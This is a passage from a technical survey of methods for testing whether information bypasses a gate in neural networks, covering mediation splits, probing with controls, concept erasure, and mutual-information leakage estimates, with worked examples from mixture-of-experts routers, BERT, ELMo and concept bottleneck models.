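Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, call the choice between the two orders "somewhat arbitrary" in many settings, and describe averaging the two results as one possible summary. In the running example, the average gives the gate 83%. But in the drug-and-protein example it would give each part 50%, which hides that neither does anything alone.

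Reporting both shares is better, because each gives the effect of a different intervention. If an operator closed the gate on every question, the difference between hard and easy questions would fall from 0.90 to 0.25, a reduction of 72%. If the operator opened it on every question, the difference would fall to 0.05, a reduction of 94%. Robins and Greenland pointed out that even when researchers can't separate direct and mediated effects, they can still estimate the part of an effect that controlling the intermediate variable would prevent. If a tester reports only one share, readers can't interpret it without knowing which order the tester chose.

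### Choosing the gate value and the gates

When a gate has more than two settings, each hard question needs a closely matched easy donor to supply G(x₀). Vig and colleagues used sentences that differed in one word, so they matched closely, but a hard math problem has no obvious easy version.

An effect is also harder to divide when a model has routers in many layers. Daniel and colleagues show that with only two mediators, where the first can affect the second, there are 24 ways to divide a total effect among the separate paths. A full division is impractical with 48 routers, so the practical solution is to treat them all as one block and transfer their values together.

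Adding up the separate effects of a block's parts can't replace measuring the whole block at once. In the small version of GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that the mediated effects of separate neurons summed to 4.0, while transferring all the neurons at once gave 112.3 on the same scale. However, their block contained every neuron that could carry the changed word's effect, so its mediated effect had to equal the total effect. Similarly, if a block includes parts of the bypass, the share attributed to the gate will be too large.

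### Errors from a compressed cache

*Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (Gu, 2026) applied the four-run design to the routers of OLMoE-1B-7B. Storing a language model's cached states of earlier tokens with 4 bits per number, a form of quantization, saves memory, but the rounding errors make the model slightly worse at predicting text. Some of this damage arises because the same experts work with less accurate numbers, and the rest arises because the errors also reach the routers, which then select different experts or weight them differently.

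Here the "input condition" is whether the cache is exact or quantized, so both conditions use the same text and the matching problem disappears. Gu ran the model on 96 texts, always supplying the true previous tokens, and recorded the loss in nats per token. Two runs were ordinary: one with an exact cache and one with a quantized cache. In a third, the model computed with the quantized cache but used the experts and weights recorded from the exact run. The fourth did the reverse. The table gives the increase in loss over the exact run, calculated from the effects in one of Gu's experiments:

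| | Routes from the exact run | Routes from the quantized run |
|---|---|---|
| Exact cache | 0 | 0.0092 |
| Quantized cache | 0.0582 | 0.0757 |

Gu defines the route-mediated fraction as the bottom-right cell minus the bottom-left cell, divided by the total damage, which here is 0.0175 / 0.0757, or 0.23. An earlier run of the same experiment gave 0.31, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.41. Five further runs on the same model averaged 0.31, and a set of texts held back until the end gave 0.43. A range from a quarter to two-fifths therefore summarizes these results more fairly than any single figure.

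In the other order, with an exact cache, the changed routes raised the loss by only 0.0092 nats, or 12% of the total. The interaction is 0.0083 nats, with an interval from 0.0039 to 0.0124, so it is unlikely to be chance. It is positive here, whereas it was negative in the running example, which means that a changed route does more harm when the numbers the experts receive are also inaccurate. An engineer who wants to know how much restoring the original routes would help a quantized model needs the 0.0175 figure, because the experts would still be receiving inaccurate numbers after the repair.

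For the same reason, Gu warns that the route-mediated fraction is not a natural indirect effect. In Pearl's definition, everything except the gate stays in its original condition. Here that means an exact cache, and the effect is 0.0092. Gu's numerator compares two routes under a quantized cache, so it includes the interaction. Daniel and colleagues call the version that includes the interaction the "total" natural indirect effect and Pearl's version the "pure" one. Gu's fraction also includes the effect of the weights, so the choice of experts alone may account for less.

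As with any clamp, the unnatural combinations in the two mixed runs may also disrupt the network, and the four-run design would attribute that disruption to the gate or the bypass.

### Large effects that cancel

The changed routes raise the loss by an average of only 0.0175 nats per token because much larger effects on individual tokens mostly cancel. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, Gu separated the tokens on which the changed routes raised the loss from those on which they lowered it. The increases contributed +0.204 nats and the decreases −0.182, leaving a net effect of about 0.02, roughly a tenth of either part.

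Gu saw the same pattern in OLMoE with a different intervention, which smoothed the boundary where a router switches from one expert to another. Smoothing had an effect of 0.043 nats on tokens with harmful route changes and an opposite effect of 0.047 nats on tokens with helpful ones, for a net effect of about 0.002 nats. A remedy that weakens all route changes equally therefore loses almost as much as it gains.

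Sorting tokens by the sign of their own effect always produces one positive group and one negative group, even if the changes have no pattern. The split shows that individual effects are large, but not that there are two kinds of route change. Gu could not predict the sign. The gap between the scores of the last expert selected and the first one rejected identified tokens with a changed route fairly well (AUROC 0.77), but it was no better than chance at distinguishing harmful changes from helpful ones (0.49). More complex predictors that used router statistics from all 16 layers also failed to predict the sign.

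To distinguish this kind of cancellation from a gate that does little on every input, a tester should report the mean absolute effect alongside the ordinary mean, as Du and colleagues did for Gemma. The tester should also compare the mean absolute effect with the usual random control.

### When the total is close to zero

The gate's share of the total effect is meaningless when the gate and the bypass have opposing effects. Pearl gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots directly but also lowers the risk of clots by preventing pregnancy, which raises it. Suppose a gate raises the rate of some behavior by 0.30, a bypass lowers it by 0.28, and they do not interact. The total effect is 0.02, so the gate's share is 1,500%. The tester should report the two effects and leave out the ratio.

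Even when both effects have the same sign, a small total effect makes the ratio unstable. Gu interprets the route-mediated fraction only if the total damage is positive and its confidence interval excludes zero. Gu also divides the summed route damage by the summed total damage instead of calculating a ratio for each text, because a text with almost no total damage could produce a very large ratio.

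Gu's main experiments only simulated 4-bit storage by rounding the numbers. When Gu switched to software that actually stores the cache in 4 bits, the total damage was 0.0082 nats, about a ninth of the damage in the simulation. The route-mediated fraction was 0.19, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.39. The test was inconclusive because this interval is compatible with both the simulated result and no route effect.

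The share also changed with the amount of damage. In the simulation, it rose from 31% to 58% when total damage was about five times as large, then fell slightly at higher levels. With the real software, it fell from 19% at 4 bits to 9% at 2 bits. A figure such as "31% through the router" therefore describes one model at one level of damage. Gu presents the work as a pilot. The quantized cache caused no clear drop in accuracy on 500 multiple-choice science questions, so the division so far applies only to small changes in loss, not to wrong answers.

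## Probing later states for blocked information

The tests so far all watch behavior, so they miss information that gets past a gate without changing the readout on the questions tested. That information could still change behavior on other questions. A tester can look for it directly with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal state. The procedure has five steps:

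1. Name the property that the gate should block. In the running example this is the question's difficulty, not its content.
2. Choose states that the network computes after the gate has acted but before the behavior begins. The model deliberates at length more often on hard questions even with the gate closed, so a state from the middle of an answer could reveal difficulty just through the text already written. The state at the last token of the question avoids this.
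3. Divide the questions into groups that share a source, such as a topic or a template, and keep each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, did this with x-rays of the same patient.
4. Train a new probe on the training groups and score it on the others.
5. Compare the score with those of the same kind of probe given only the gate's value, only the words of the question, or shuffled labels.

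### The gate's own value is permitted information

In the running example, the gate always matches the question's difficulty, so any later state that registers whether the gate opened also reveals difficulty perfectly. A probe would therefore score 100% even in the rival model where only the gate matters and nothing has leaked.

To avoid this, the tester sets the gate before collecting the states, either to the same value for every question or by a coin toss for each one. The tester must train the probe on states from these runs, because a probe trained on ordinary runs may have learned to read only the gate's value. The table shows the best accuracy a probe could reach in three cases, with equal numbers of hard and easy questions.

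| What the later state holds | Ordinary runs | Coin toss | Coin toss, probe also sees the gate | Gate clamped shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the gate is open | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The question's difficulty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only whether the gate matches the difficulty | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The last row adapts an example from He and colleagues. Difficulty can't be inferred from the state alone, but it can be inferred from the state and the gate's setting together. A linear probe would miss this even if it were given the gate's setting, because it can only add up weighted inputs and the answer depends on the combination. Clamping the gate lets even a linear probe detect the leak. The tester should repeat the clamp at each setting, since a path may carry information about difficulty at only one of them.

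Sometimes the tester has recorded states but can't rerun the network. The alternative is to measure what the state adds to the gate's value. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline joined to the state and another on the baseline joined to zeros, then subtract the scores. With the gate's value g as the baseline and s as the state, the result is

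Score([g; s]) − Score([g; 0]).

Probing the state alone and subtracting the gate's score would be simpler, but it underestimates what the state adds when the state lacks information the gate already provides. Hewitt and colleagues found this effect in the language model ELMo, with word identity as the baseline. For the second layer, subtraction gave 0.16 bits of information about a word's part of speech beyond the baseline, while conditional probing gave 0.20 bits.

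This method can't help with ordinary runs of the running example, because the gate already predicts difficulty perfectly there and the difference is zero whatever the state contains. Conditioning works only if the gate and the property disagree on some questions.

The probe also needs a suitable score. Suppose the gate matches difficulty on 90% of questions, and the state holds a separate signal of difficulty that is also right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Combining the two still gives 90% accuracy, because when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. But the remaining uncertainty about difficulty falls from 0.47 bits to 0.26, so a score based on log-probability would detect the leak even though accuracy doesn't change. Scoring the probe separately on questions with the same gate setting would also detect it.

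He et al. found a real case in which comparing a probe with permitted information missed a leak. They studied numerical summaries of chest x-rays that a hospital might share to help others detect a collapsed lung. The summaries should not reveal whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. The diagnosis alone ranks a patient with a tube above one without it 88.6% of the time (AUROC 0.886). After the researchers removed the linear traces of the tube, a probe reached only 0.804, so the summaries seemed to reveal no more than the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe still reached 0.771, where chance is 0.5.

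The removal had mainly disrupted comparisons between patients with different diagnoses, which dominate the overall score. The within-diagnosis figure depends partly on a small group, since images from only 34 patients per test set show a tube but no collapsed lung. Even so, the lower end of its 95% interval is 0.744. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) likewise reports that low overall leakage doesn't imply low leakage once the task label is fixed.

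### Why the probe has to be new and strong

Some designers train a network to hide a property by training it against an adversary, a classifier that learns to predict the property while the network learns to make it fail. The property can remain even when the adversary scores poorly, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, for which they used dialect as a proxy. Half the tweets came from each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

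After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the finished network's states for the same tweets, was right 56.0% of the time. The figure was 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Across four combinations of task and hidden attribute, new classifiers reached 56.0 to 63.1%, while the adversaries stayed near 50%. Adversarial training did remove some information, since a classifier reached 64.5% when the sentiment network had no adversary. The gap probably arose because the network was trained against only one adversary, which had to keep adjusting as the network changed. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's score to 54.8%, but no variant reliably brought it to chance.

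A new probe can still be too weak to detect the blocked information. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) tested systems that compress a photo of a face so that a receiver can tell whether the person is smiling but not whether the person is male. They probed each trained system with a standard probe and then with a larger one, trained for ten times as many passes at four learning rates. The table gives the probes' accuracy in predicting whether the person is male.

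| System | Standard probe | Stronger probe |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| MaxEnt-ARL, an earlier protection method | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| LEAPSC, the new method | 55.2% | 53.5% |

With the standard probe, the two protection methods tied and both looked better than no protection. With the stronger probe, MaxEnt-ARL's advantage almost disappeared. The stronger probe scored lower on LEAPSC, but this isn't evidence of better protection, because an attacker can use whichever probe works best. Eid and colleagues say the stronger probe may have overfitted. If we take the higher probe score for each system, LEAPSC is about two points ahead, based on only three training runs per system.

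A strong probe can also find information in more than one form. Suppose one number in the state is always 0 on easy questions and either +1 or −1, equally often, on hard ones. Its average is 0 for both kinds of question, so a linear probe learns nothing from it. A small neural network can learn that any value other than 0 means "hard" and be right every time.

### Probes that learn the property by themselves

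A strong probe can also score well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from ELMo's internal state. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part-of-speech label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

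| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang define "selectivity" as the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on random labels. The large neural network gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it learned the random labels almost as well, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

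The control should match the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. In the running example, that might be the question's topic: if nearly all the calculus questions are hard, a probe may learn to recognize calculus instead of difficulty. To test for this, the tester can give each topic a random "hard" or "easy" label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. If no topic appears in both the training and test sets, the control should score about 50%, since nothing predicts a new topic's random label. A much higher score would mean that the topics in the two sets overlap.

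In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the likely shortcut for a probe is a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis perform better than this control.

A high control score may be due partly to the state and partly to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that a state may itself identify the word, which makes random labels easier to learn.

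The same problem affects any gate in a language model that has to let the question through. A question's difficulty depends on its content, so a powerful enough probe could compute the difficulty from the content alone, even if the network never did. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the original but is much harder to use. They therefore include the type of probe in the claim about what information is accessible from a state.

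If a gate is meant to hide information from anyone who can see the later states, the tester should use the strongest probe available and count any success as a leak. But if the claim is that the rest of the network doesn't receive a ready-made signal of difficulty, success by a powerful probe is unsurprising. A better test is to clamp the gate and check whether the same kind of probe can read difficulty more easily from the later state than from the question's words. If it can, the network has probably computed difficulty on a path around the gate.

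### Information that is readable but not used

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) studied how much irrelevant information survives a bottleneck. They showed images to three vision-language models and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes on each model's internal states and on its logits, the scores it gives to possible next words. They kept all questions about the same image in the same data split.

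The next table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes, where the probe had to identify properties of the object in question.

| What the probe saw | Color (chance 12%) | Shape (chance 33%) | Size (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best internal state | 85% | 100% | 89% |
| About 30–40 top logits | 84% | 87% | 73% |
| Logits for 10–13 variants of "yes" and "no" | 36% | 54% | 65% |
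| Two top logits | 14% | 37% | 56% |

The top two logits, for "yes" and "no", held little information beyond what the answer requires. But probes could identify the color from a few dozen logits almost as well as from the whole internal state, partly because the question often names the color. Probes could also identify properties that the question didn't mention with above-chance accuracy, even from the logits for variants of "yes" and "no". They were less accurate about other objects in the scene. When counting those objects from a few dozen logits, their average error was 1.51, compared with 2.00 for guessing and 0.60 from the best internal state.

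Like the decimals of a soft gate, these scores can carry much more information than the choice they determine. The models in this experiment answered with the word that had the highest logit, so small differences among the lower logits can reveal an object's size without affecting the answer. As Fedzechkina and colleagues note, probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. Similarly, in RouteVerify, a probe could read correctness from router scores, but swapping those scores had little or no label-specific effect.

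*Decodability is Not Causality*, the deception experiment on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, examined this gap within a single probe. Tiwari and colleagues started with a linear probe that distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98). They broke the model's internal state into 16,384 features and ranked them twice, once by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's and once by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to a small change in the feature.

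The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features. Removing features that only the probe's ranking favored shifted the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for removing an equal number that both rankings favored. But removing the features that both favored changed about twice as many of the model's answers. The features that most affect a probe's reading can therefore differ from those that most affect the model's answers.

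Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, more than removing 16 features from either ranking or from their overlap, so the model may still have used what the probe read. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 features by combining their match to the probe with how active they were, removing them changed 17.6%. The experiment shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features the model uses, a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The contrast also shrank when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Removing features high in both rankings then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for those high only in the probe's ranking and 1.0% for random features. These results come from one model, one layer and one task.

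### Erasing the information and running the network again

Amnesic probing tests whether the network uses the information a probe has found. The tester erases that information from the state, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the network's behavior changes.

One common eraser is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). Let x be the state, μ its average, Σ its covariance matrix, and σ the covariance between the state and the property. For a property expressed as a single number, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives the erased state as

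r(x) = x − σ [σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [σᵀΣ⁻¹σ].

The first bracket is the best linear prediction of the property from the state, measured from its average. The formula subtracts σ scaled in proportion to that prediction. The covariance between the new state and the property is then σ − σ = 0, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess on the data used to fit the eraser. Among linear methods that achieve this, LEACE changes the state least.

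In the running example, the tester clamps the gate shut, fits the eraser to the resulting states, and applies it after the gate. If the rate of long deliberation on hard questions falls from 30% toward 5% while the rate on easy questions stays at 5%, the bypass was probably using the erased information. The tester also needs the usual random control and coherence check.

Fitting the eraser to ordinary runs would be a mistake because the gate's value always matches the question's difficulty there. The eraser would remove the gate's signal too, so behavior could change even without a bypass. This side effect was large in the chest x-rays. When He and colleagues erased information about tubes from all patients together, a linear probe's AUROC for the permitted diagnosis fell from 0.907 to 0.731. When they erased only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis, it fell to 0.865.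 Within each diagnosis, tubes were about equally readable after either erasure.

Erasure can also leave nonlinear traces. He and colleagues applied LEACE to the internal states of four image models, using 85 pairs of facial attributes. On new data, linear probes given only the erased state averaged 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90. One reason, according to *MANCE* (2026), is that LEACE equalizes the two groups' averages but not their spread, as in the example with 0 and ±1. A network's later layers are nonlinear, so they may be able to use what remains. Stronger methods exist, but they can leave less room for other information. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the property became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the state.

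Later layers can rebuild an erased signal. The astronomy study erased the direction that represented how far an object's image extends in space. After the next attention step, a linear probe still explained 90.9% of the variation in this property, compared with 91.2% without erasure. Other parts of the state evidently contained enough information to reconstruct it. A tester should therefore probe several later layers after the erasure and erase the information again wherever it returns.

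Replacing a value may work better than removing it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in BERT, which had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. Both approaches edited BERT's record of whether the subject was singular or plural. Separate probes then measured how fully the edit achieved its aim (completeness) and how little it disturbed the record of another noun's number (selectivity). A score of 1 is perfect on both. The table gives the final-layer results at each method's best setting.

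| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the property, linearly | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Removes the property, linearly | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Gives it the opposite value, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Gives it the opposite value, nonlinearly | 0.89 | 0.40 |

At most settings, AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time, although BERT's normal accuracy was 98.6%. The nonlinear replacement methods worked better than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to removal. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the probes that scored these edits were never trained on a state like the one removal is meant to produce. But the rest of the network wasn't trained on such states either, which is another reason to prefer a value that occurs naturally. *Inference Time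 Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reports perfect completeness for its own method.

In the running example, the tester could clamp the gate shut and edit the state on hard questions to look like the state on easy ones. If the network then deliberates at length less often, that is evidence that the bypass uses information about difficulty, provided the edit hasn't disturbed much else. If nothing changes, the network may not use that information, or it may use a trace that the edit missed.

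### When the probe finds nothing

A probe can miss information that a state contains. In the main test of LEAPSC by Eid and colleagues, a probe with access to the protected state correctly predicted whether the person was male 54.8% of the time. Another probe, which saw only the system's judgment of whether the person was smiling, reached 57.4%, because smiling and sex are correlated in the dataset. The system makes that judgment from the protected state, so the first probe missed information that was available to it.

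If a probe succeeds on new groups of inputs while the gate is clamped, the later state contains information about the property, and the probe's performance can give a lower bound on how much. This doesn't show that the network uses the information. If the probe fails, the information may still be there, because the result applies only to this probe and the data it was trained on.

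## Estimating leakage in bits

A probe's accuracy depends on how common each answer is, so accuracies for different properties are hard to compare. Mutual information puts them on one scale. For a property D of the input and a behavior B, it is

I(D;B) = H(B) − H(B|D).

The entropy H(B) = −Σ P(b) log2 P(b) is the uncertainty about the behavior, and H(B|D) is the average uncertainty that remains given D. The difference H(B) − H(B|D) is zero only if D and B are independent. It is in bits when the logarithms are base 2 and in nats when they are natural, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits.

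This quantity includes whatever the gate passes on legitimately, so it can't measure a bypass. The conditional form can:

I(D;B|G) = H(B|G) − H(B|D,G).

The conditional mutual information I(D;B|G) measures how much the behavior B reveals about the input's difficulty D to someone who already knows the gate's value G. To look for leakage in a later state S, the tester replaces B with S. If D has two equally likely values, a fair coin toss sets G, and S records only whether G matches D, then I(D;S) is 0 but I(D;S|G) is 1 bit.

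As with probes, the tester has to set the gate first, because I(D;B|G) is zero in ordinary runs of the running example even though the bypass exists. The table gives the values for equal numbers of hard and easy questions.

| Gate | Long deliberation, hard | Long deliberation, easy | I(D;B) | Best guess of difficulty from behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.714 bits | 95% correct |
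| Clamped shut | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.085 bits | 62.5% correct |
| Clamped open | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.007 bits | 52.5% correct |

With the gate shut, the model deliberates at length on 17.5% of questions, which gives H(B) = 0.669 bits. Once the question's difficulty is known, the remaining uncertainty is 0.881 bits for hard questions and 0.286 for easy ones, or 0.584 on average, which is 0.085 bits lower than H(B). If a coin toss set the gate instead, I(D;B|G) would be the average of 0.085 and 0.007, about 0.046 bits. Because this average hides the difference between the settings, a tester should report each one separately.

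### Why a small number of bits can matter

Someone who watches the model with its gate shut can guess the difficulty correctly 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, even though the leak is only 0.085 bits and knowing the difficulty for certain would take 1 bit.

One reason for the mismatch is that mutual information is an average over outcomes. In 82.5% of runs the model answers briefly, which raises the probability that the question was easy only from 50% to 58%. In the other 17.5% it deliberates at length, which raises the probability that the question was hard to 86%. The other reason is that, for small shifts in probability, information grows with the square of the shift. An observation that moves the probability of a yes/no property from 50% to 50% + δ provides about 2.9δ² bits, so a shift of five percentage points provides only 0.007 bits.

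For security, the chance of a correct guess is often what matters. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed measuring leakage by how much that chance increases. Let V(D) be the probability of the most likely value of D, and V(D|B) the average probability of a correct best guess after seeing B. The min-entropy leakage is

log2 [V(D|B) / V(D)].

In the running example with the gate shut, this is log2(0.625 / 0.5) = 0.32 bits, nearly four times the mutual information.

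Mutual information and min-entropy leakage can rank leaks in opposite orders. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) repeats an example from Smith, put here in terms of a random 64-bit password. One system reveals the whole password one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing more. A second always reveals the first nine bits. The mutual information is 8.2 bits for the first system and 9 bits for the second, so the second looks slightly worse. But an attacker guesses the password correctly one time in eight with the first system and has almost no chance with the second. The min-entropy leakage is 61 bits for the first system and 9 bits for the second.

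Min-entropy leakage has a blind spot of its own. Suppose 90% of questions are easy. With the gate shut, long deliberation then raises the probability that a question is hard from 10% to 40%, but "easy" is still the best guess. The guesser does no better than before, so the min-entropy leakage is zero, while the mutual information is 0.038 bits. Issa and colleagues avoid this with "maximal leakage", the largest possible increase in the chance of guessing any function of the input. For discrete variables it equals

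log2 Σ_b max_d P(b|d).

Maximal leakage here is log2(0.30 + 0.95) = 0.32 bits, whatever the mix of hard and easy questions. It is never smaller than the mutual information, but it still averages over outcomes, and Issa and colleagues accept that a very rare event may reveal everything. None of these measures will detect a phrase that opens a bypass in one question in a million.

### Estimating the figure from data

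When the variables are discrete, the tester can count how often each combination occurs and put the observed shares into the formula. This estimate is too high on average, because chance variation in the counts looks like dependence. For a table with r rows and c columns and N independent trials, the average excess when nothing leaks is about (r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits. With two kinds of question, two behaviors and 400 trials, the excess is 0.002 bits. But if the tester sorts a later state into 1,000 cells, the excess is 0.072 bits even with 10,000 trials, almost as much as the real leak in the running example. The tester can measure the excess by shuffling the difficulty labels and recomputing the estimate many times.

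Detecting a leak takes less data than measuring it. *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, 2025) gives the number of samples needed to distinguish zero mutual information from at least ε. If the two variables have a and c possible values, with a ≥ c, this number grows like the smaller of a^(3/4) c^(1/4) / ε and a^(2/3) c^(1/3) / ε^(4/3), up to logarithmic factors. For a large joint table, it grows more slowly than the number of cells, a × c.

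The conditional form needs more data because the tester has to compare inputs that share a gate value. If a router has thousands of possible settings in each layer, two inputs may almost never have the same gate value. Clamping solves this by giving every run the same one.

Continuous values, such as a soft gate's weight, need another method. The most popular is the KSG estimator, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, introduced in 2004. For each run, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other run, where two runs are near each other only if they are close in both variables, x and y. It then counts the runs that lie within that distance in x alone (n_x) and in y alone (n_y). The estimate, in nats, is

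ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm. If x and y are unrelated, many runs are close in one variable but not in the other, so both counts are large and the estimate is near zero.

Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, proved that the KSG estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, but this can be very slow. According to *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019), the known bound on the estimate's bias shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d is the total number of dimensions in x and y. If x and y are one number each, halving the bound takes four times as much data. With ten dimensions it takes about a thousand times as much, and a language model's hidden state has thousands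 of dimensions. A tester can compress the state to a few numbers first, but compression can only lose information, so the estimate may miss part of the leak.

For a whole hidden state, a trained network is more practical. The probes of the previous section already provide a bound. Suppose the tester clamps the gate and trains a probe to predict D from S, and the probe's average loss on new data is L, the mean of −log2 of the probability it gave to the correct label. Then

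I(D;S) ≥ H(D) − L.

With equal numbers of hard and easy questions, H(D) is 1 bit, so a probe loss of 0.9 bits shows that the state contains at least 0.1 bits about difficulty, apart from sampling error. A better probe raises this lower bound toward the true value.

Another method, MINE, trains a network to give a high score f to real pairs of input and state and a low score to shuffled pairs. The information in nats is at least the average of f over real pairs, minus the logarithm of the average of e^f over shuffled pairs. Because of the exponential, rare shuffled pairs with very high scores can dominate the second average, and if the sample contains none of them, the estimate is too high.

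### The largest leak a sample can guarantee

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves that this problem affects every method, not only MINE, and identifies an error in the proof of MINE's accuracy. The theorem covers any procedure that takes N samples and returns a lower bound that is correct with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. For any distribution and any N of at least 50, that bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability. This limit is about 34 bits for 10,000 samples and 47 bits for a million.

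The proof resembles the birthday problem. If all N samples are different, the variable may have infinitely many possible values or only some fixed multiple of N², because N draws from that many values seldom include a repeat. We can't tell these cases apart from the sample, so a lower bound guaranteed to hold in both can't exceed the entropy of the smaller one, which is roughly 2 ln N plus a constant. Mutual information between discrete variables can't exceed the entropy of either one, so the same limit applies to guaranteed lower bounds on mutual information.

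This limit matters for gates with a large capacity, but not for a yes/no property such as difficulty, which can leak at most 1 bit. Nuriyev and Kulp's lower figure for the routers of gpt-oss-20b was 206 bits per token, and guaranteeing a leak of that size without assumptions about the distribution would take around 10³⁰ samples. A guaranteed figure of 30 bits from 10,000 samples may therefore reflect the sample size more than the leak, and the true figure could be far higher. A reported figure of several hundred bits must either rest on such assumptions or lack a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimate without a guarantee, which approximates two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other. It can reach large values, but it may be too high or too low.

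A tester can avoid the limit by drawing the inputs from a known distribution, so that H(X) is known exactly. A decoder that recovers the inputs from the later state then gives a valid lower bound, as a probe does. For example, if a decoder reliably recovers random 100-bit strings, a few hundred trials are enough to show a leak of nearly 100 bits. The result holds for random strings, which may leak more or less than ordinary text.

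### Leakage scores for concept bottleneck models

Researchers have studied leakage in bits most closely in concept bottleneck models. Datasets for these models list the true value of every concept, so a tester can compare the information a concept's number contains with the information it should contain.

Parisini and colleagues define two scores. Let cᵢ be the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ the model's prediction of it, and y the correct answer to the task. The concepts-task leakage score is

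CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y)).

It is positive when the predicted concept reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. The interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison between two concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a model's overall score is the average over its concepts or pairs of concepts. Parisini and colleagues use the KSG estimator to measure the information. Its bias depends on the number of dimensions, so they don't subtract estimates for true concepts from estimates for vectors with many dimensions.

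Their small example, in which the answer is "yes" if either of two concepts is true, shows how large the concepts-task score can be. Suppose the concepts are independent and each is true half the time. The answer then has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and knowing the first concept's true value provides 0.31 of those bits. If training turns the first concept's number into a copy of the answer, the number provides all 0.81 bits, and the concept's score is (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81 = 0.62.

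(Scores with the same name are not always comparable. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) divides both terms of the interconcept score by the entropies of the predicted concepts, which can give a different value.)

To check whether the scores matter for behavior, Parisini and colleagues compared them with the effect of concept interventions. In a concept intervention, the tester replaces predicted concepts with their true values and records how often the final answer is correct. Correcting a concept should help, or at least do no harm. If accuracy falls, the last stage was probably using something else in the number that the correction overwrote. Their intervention score is

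S_int is the accuracy of a last stage trained on true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own last stage when given all the true concepts.

The first term accounts for a last stage that is too simple to compute the answer even from true concepts. A score of 0 means the model's last stage loses nothing when it receives true concepts. The next table compares pairs of models with almost the same accuracy on three artificial datasets.

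| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|
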